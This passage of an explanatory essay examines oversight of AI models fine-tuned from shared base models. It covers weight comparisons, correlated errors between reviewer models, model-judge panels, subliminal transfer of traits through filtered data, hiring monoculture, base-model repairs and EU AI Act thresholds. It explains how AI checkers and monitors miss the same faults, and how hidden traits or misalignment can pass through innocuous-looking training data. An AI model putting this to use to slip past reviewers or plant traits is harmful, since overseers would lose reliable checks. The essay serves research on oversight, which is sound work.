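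These models are probably much easier to read than commercial ones. Researchers trained each on a single theme, so a constant push towards that theme reduced the training error on every example. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the push from three models as they ran. All three got worse at their fine-tuning text, and two got better at ordinary text, as one would expect if they had overfitted.

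Adding one part of unrelated, ordinary text to ten parts of fine-tuning text greatly weakened the traces, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify even the general aim of the fine-tuning. The mixing also interfered with learning the intended facts in one model, but the others learned them nearly as well as without the mixing. Broad training, such as that used to turn a base model into a chatbot, left little or no trace, while adapting image-and-text models to a field left a partial one.

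A commercial legal or coding model, trained on many kinds of task, would therefore be harder to interpret than the test models. Builders also have good reasons to mix in ordinary data. In the poisonous-recipe experiment, mixing kept the fault from showing up in answers to standard questions, and it would probably weaken the trace in the internal numbers too. A comparison that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe, though anything it does find is worth following up.

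Having a base to compare with is still an advantage. A bespoke model starts from random weights, so subtracting its starting point leaves the entire model to interpret. Its developer can compare versions saved at different stages of training to see what changed, but the earlier version is not a widely used and well-tested model. The advantage shrinks as the builder trains the base more. With a model like Composer 2.5, most of what an overseer might want to understand would be in the difference between the model and its base.

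The method also requires the weights of both models, which limits who can use it. Harvey has both sets, but an outsider can't download Composer 2, and a customer who fine-tunes a rented model may have neither set. Outside overseers would need the builder's cooperation, or a rule that requires it.

Subtraction also cancels whatever the two models share. With the lending assistant, a comparison might show that fine-tuning made the unfair decisions more common, but not that the base was already prone to them. If Moonshot had left a fault in Kimi K3 and Harvey's adapter didn't affect it, the difference would not show it.

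## What a common base does to independent checks and responsibility

A second model that reviews a derived model's work might catch a fault that came from the base, as long as the two models don't fail on the same cases. Independent checks are the last of the seven oversight properties, and the one a common base seems most likely to weaken.

### When two checkers miss the same faults

Suppose two checkers each miss a proportion p of faults. The proportion that both miss is

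p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both checkers miss exactly the same faults. If each misses 10% and the misses are unrelated, 1% of faults get past both. If the correlation is 0.6, the figure is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 6.4%. The second checker then catches only about a third of what the first one missed, instead of nine tenths.

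In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured this overlap for pairs of downloadable models. They had 15 models from five families judge the same true and false claims. They took each model's verdict from its text and from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal numbers. With one type of probe, the average correlation between two models' mistakes was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families.

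For checkers that each miss 10% of faults, that difference would reduce the share missed by both from 4.2% to 3.3%. Even this small gain was unreliable in the experiment. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another type of probe, models from different families did slightly worse than models from the same family, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

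Accuracy made a bigger difference. If the checkers miss different proportions, p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose a builder sticks with a reviewer from the drafter's own family, with a correlation of 0.36, but finds one that misses 5% of faults instead of 10%. Then 2.9% of faults get past both, compared with 3.3% from changing families. If a builder has to choose between an accurate reviewer and an unrelated one, the accurate one is therefore usually the better choice.

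However, that advice comes from tests on simple factual claims. The overlap could be much larger for a fault that both checkers inherited from the base model, such as the lending assistant's tendency towards unfair decisions, which it had before its builder trained it. Such a fault would barely affect an average over many kinds of question.

### How much of the overlap comes from the base

Models make many of the same mistakes even when they share no known base. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that both got wrong. On one set of 14,042 questions with four choices each, pairs drawn from 71 models agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three wrong answers. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten choices, pairs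 agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes some pairs of models more alike than others. In the larger set, two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures agreed about 40% of the time when both were wrong. Sharing an architecture added 7.6 percentage points and sharing a developer added 6.6, so a pair that shared both would agree about 54% of the time. About two thirds of that pair's agreement beyond what guessing would produce would remain if they shared neither. This is only a rough guide to the effect of a shared base, because two models can have the same architecture without starting from the same weights.

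Closely related models can give the same wrong answer far more often than these averages. When a Llama model that handles images and a related text-only model were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.9% of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. If a company hasn't named its base model, as Cursor at first hadn't for Composer 2, an overseer could look for matches like these. A match would be a reason to ask the company about its base model, but it wouldn't prove that the two models share one.

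Capable models also tend to make more similar mistakes. On the four-choice questions, two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed on wrong answers 13.5 points more often than an average pair, while having the same developer added only 2.2 points. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, and compared only models from different developers. Their measure of similarity has the form

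κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions agree on 82% of them by chance, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 92.8%, κ is 0.6, as for the two correlated checkers above. The full version also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

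Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

Similar training data is an obvious possible cause of shared errors, but its effect is hard to isolate. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models make rough estimates of quantities and found that they tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. It lists similar training text, the questions themselves and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes, and finds that the answer key explains little. Errors were not distinguishably more correlated between models from the same family than between other models. But on one set of questions, the errors in two answers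 from a single model correlated at 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. Having a second copy of a model review the first copy's work is therefore a poor check, though an unrelated model is also far from independent.

### Hard questions and shared blind spots

Some of the overlap in errors may come from hard questions. Suppose one question in six is hard, and two models each get all the easy questions right and 60% of the hard ones wrong, independently of each other. Each model is wrong on 10% of all questions. Both are wrong on 0.6 × 0.6 × 1/6, or 6%, even if they share no base.

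When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, adjusted for question difficulty in the data Kim and colleagues had used, much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own results. When they used only OpenAI's models, the models no longer seemed correlated, because any question that all of them failed counted as hard. The correlation came back as the researchers added other developers' models. So if every available model has the same blind spot, this method will classify the questions it affects as hard.

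*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) avoids that problem by measuring difficulty by how much people disagreed. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and 100 people had already judged each pair. On the main test, the panel was right 72% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have been right about 94% of the time. Differences in difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall. Apparently, the questions that are hard for models are often not the ones that are hard for people.

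When two checkers miss the same fault, the cause matters little to an overseer because the fault gets through either way, but the cause does affect the remedy. A builder can replace a reviewer that shares a base model with the drafter, but changing suppliers won't help with a question that every model gets wrong.

### Panels and judges

Kohli also calculated how many independent votes a panel is worth. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the number is

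k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The best single judge matched the whole panel on the main test and beat it on another, 84.2% to 77.7%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. The panel included GPT-4o and other models that are now old. Newer models may be wrong less often, but if Goel and colleagues are right about the trend, the errors they still make may overlap more.

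Similarity also affects the scores one model gives another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, which has known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across all nine, judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A company that grades its legal assistant with another model from the same family could easily overrate the assistant.

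Choosing the panel carefully helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) took different models' answers to the same ordinary prompts and compressed them in pairs. If two answers compress to a much smaller size together than separately, the models probably write in similar ways. After a correction for length and the mix of characters, this measure helped to predict which of 38 models would give the same wrong answers on unrelated tests. Panels of five models chosen to be diverse gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable panels. The method needs only the models' outputs, so it works on models with private weights.

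An overseer can also give less weight to judges that tend to err together. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) did this with three judges and got higher accuracy than simple voting. Kohli found that two older ways of combining votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost because its judges' errors were correlated. Neither result suggests that a better way of combining votes can replace a judge that makes different errors.

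An overseer can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, for instance that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in ten of 100 pairs, and in six of those pairs both also accept the true one. An overseer can count those six without knowing which claims are true. In the other four, both models reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and look like correct ones. A model trained to avoid contradicting itself would make mostly consistent errors, so a low count of shared contradictions is weak evidence that two checkers are reliable.

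Ordinary software can check for some faults in place of a language model. It can look up whether each case cited in a memo exists, and it shares no training with the drafter. It can't judge whether a case supports the argument, so a lawyer still has to read at least some of the memos.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training one model on another's output can make the two more alike in ways that no reader of the data would notice. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported this effect in the 2025 paper *Subliminal Learning*. The cat-loving Qwen model that Minder and colleagues examined came from research on it.

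*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student", made from the same base model, on the remaining lists. The student never receives the instruction about owls, but afterwards it often names the owl as its favourite animal.

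A model with only two weights, u and v, shows how this could happen. Suppose its numerical outputs depend on u + v, and its liking for owls depends on v alone. Training has raised the teacher's v by 0.2, so its numerical outputs are also 0.2 higher. A student that starts from the same base and learns to match those outputs will adjust u and v equally, because both affect the outputs equally. Each rises by 0.1, so the student gets half of the teacher's extra liking for owls. In a model from a different base, the numerical outputs and the liking for owls might depend on different weights, so learning to match the outputs would not affect the liking for owls.

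According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), the original paper's theory also depended on teacher and student starting from the same weights, and its experiments found no transfer between models with different starting weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for teachers that have only received an instruction, in which the instruction works like a push on the teacher's internal numbers. The push measured in one version of the OLMo model helped predict the number lists that another version produced, but a push measured in a different model family did not.

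In later experiments, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect appeared with adapters but not with full fine-tuning, and that it was strongest at intermediate ranks (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*). The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. One student model answered "wolf" about 50% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 13% of the time with an empty prompt, not far above the 9% it started from.

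Feng and colleagues traced the pattern across ranks to the learning rate. When they chose the best rate for each rank, the smallest adapters picked up the teacher's preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, a model with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned model. Larger adapters caught up when the researchers penalised large changes to the weights, and full fine-tuning also transferred the preference when given far more data. The effect therefore doesn't require adapters, but a builder who uses a small adapter to limit changes may strengthen it.

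Tang and colleagues found that a common base isn't strictly necessary for transfer either, though transfer is far weaker without one. They compared students of a biased teacher with control students trained by an unbiased one. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any of the controls, with a median increase of 35 percentage points among them. When the two models had different starting weights and had received their training data in a different order, 19% exceeded every control, and the median increase was less than one point.

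These experiments mostly involve favourite animals, and a serious fault might not pass from model to model as easily. Still, training a reviewer on the drafter's output would be unwise if both have the same base, because filtering the text may not remove whatever carries the drafter's biases. A builder who needs such data could have people write it, or generate it with a model from another developer.

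### When every firm uses the same ranking

Dependence can also do harm when separate organisations make decisions with the same model. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a group of firms can make worse decisions by adopting an algorithm more accurate than any firm's own staff.

Suppose two firms each want to hire one person, and of three candidates one is outstanding and two are ordinary. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest candidate still available on its list. A firm's own staff put the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. An algorithm that both firms can buy does better, with 70%, 15% and 15%, but gives both firms the same list. (These figures are invented.)

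If both firms rely on their own staff, the firm that chooses first hires the outstanding candidate 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm hires that candidate 70% of the time. Its staff rank the candidate first in 60% of cases and second in 20%, and in half of that 20% the first firm has already hired the person ranked higher. So one of the firms hires the outstanding candidate in 60% + 40% × 70%, or 88%, of cases. If both use the algorithm, one of them hires the candidate unless the shared ranking puts that person last, which happens in 15% of cases, so the figure is 85%.

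Neither firm has a reason to go back to its own staff, as the chance that firm A gets the outstanding candidate shows:

| | Firm B uses its staff | Firm B uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A uses its staff | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm A uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both buy it. Each ends up with a 42.5% chance, when it could have had 44%. The loss comes from giving up a second, independent look at the candidates, not from a fault in the algorithm. If the algorithm were much more accurate, say 90% first and 5% second, both firms would gain from using it.

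Kim and colleagues estimated the possible effect on applicants by having 20 models rate real résumés. They assumed each employer interviews the top quarter of its list. If 20 employers ranked people at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, and if every employer used the same list, 75% would get none. Random hiring is not the goal, since an unsuitable applicant should be turned down everywhere, but a suitable applicant whom one model underrates has fewer other chances if all the models make similar mistakes.

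Researchers dispute how much this matters, including one who helped prove the original result. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture makes people more likely to be shut out everywhere, and conclude that the remaining objections have some force but are not decisive. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss of overall welfare in one model of a hiring market and finds no grave risk. Neither result does much to reassure an overseer, who wants a second opinion because the first may be wrong.

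### What a repair to the base can reach

One argument in the debate over Drexler's forecast was that most important AI systems would be built on a few base models, so a fault in one of them could spread throughout the economy. The other part of the argument was that a small number of developers would be easier to control, and that the two effects would roughly cancel.

Whether they cancel depends on how far a supplier's repairs reach. Suppose a supplier finds that its base model gives dangerous advice about drug doses and trains a corrected version.

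| How the builder uses the base | What the repair does for the product |
|---|---|
| Rents the supplier's current version | Arrives with the update, after which the builder must retest the product |
| Has a fine-tuned copy on the supplier's servers | Nothing, until somebody trains a new copy from the corrected base |
| Runs an adapter on downloaded weights | Nothing, until the builder downloads the new base and, usually, retrains the adapter |
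| Has fully fine-tuned the downloaded weights | Nothing, until the builder repeats its training or corrects its own copy |

A supplier that rents out a model keeps central control of it. The supplier can correct thousands of products in a day, though a bad update can damage them just as quickly, and it can withdraw fine-tuned copies that it hosts. If the weights are downloadable, the supplier can publish a new version and a warning, but it can't recall existing copies. It may not even know whom to warn, because developers aren't required to record which model they built on.

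Further training makes a repair to the base model harder to adopt. Cursor would have to repeat all of its own training, which took most of Composer 2.5's computing, to start again from a corrected Kimi K2.5. It would probably prefer to correct its own model, and would then have to check for itself whether the correction had worked.

Derived models inherit a lack of knowledge more reliably than a tendency to refuse. Control over a few suppliers is therefore most useful before they release a model, and it is much more useful for limiting what derived models know than for governing how they behave.

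### Who answers for a modified model

When a derived model causes harm, its builder and the base model's developer can each blame the other's training. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines for dividing responsibility between them under the EU's AI Act. A company that modifies a general-purpose model counts as the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Providers have duties such as documenting how they trained the model. Under the Act as adopted, the Commission could begin enforcing those duties in August 2026.

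Cursor would be the provider of Composer 2.5 under any reasonable way of counting, because its own training used about 5.7 times as much computing as the base, or 17 times the threshold. It seems right that the company that took a general model and did most of the work would have to account for that work.

Most of the other companies probably fall well below the line. Harvey trained its adapter on about 150 chips for two months. That would exceed a third of the compute used to train Kimi K3 only if Moonshot had used fewer than 450 similar chips over the same period, and leading developers use tens of thousands. Thomson Reuters changed every weight in its Qwen model, but its final run cost less than $450,000. That run would make Thomson Reuters the provider only if the original training cost less than about $1.35 million at the same prices.

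Computing is relatively easy to measure, but it's a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. A rank-1 adapter can make a model broadly misaligned with very little computing. If regulators compare each company's work separately with the original, three companies could each add 30% of the original's computing in turn without any of them becoming the provider, although together they would have added 90%. The threshold is a reasonable way to decide who should document a large training run, but it doesn't ensure that anybody tests a lightly modified model. Other rules may apply to the product that contains the model.

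*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) examines how regulation changes what companies are willing to spend on quality. It describes a market in which one supplier offers a base model, and two competing companies pay to fine-tune it and then to run the result. Rules that push the two companies to compete on price also give them less reason to pay for fine-tuning, because they earn less from each sale. In the paper's model, such rules benefit consumers only if computing or preparing data is expensive. Subsidies for computing help only if those costs are low, so the better policy may change as computing gets cheaper.

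In the economic model, rules that encourage competition on quality, such as a ban on misleading claims about what a product can do, always benefit consumers. They also raise the supplier's profits and lower those of the two companies that build on its AI model, so those companies have a reason to oppose them. The economic model has only one supplier, which keeps the weights on its own servers, so it doesn't describe companies that build on downloadable models. It measures benefits to consumers and profits to companies, and doesn't directly address who should pay when an AI model harms a third party.

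A requirement to publish each derived model's base and safety results would probably have a similar effect, because customers could compare products on more than price. Overseers could also use these records to avoid choosing a reviewer derived from the model it is supposed to check.
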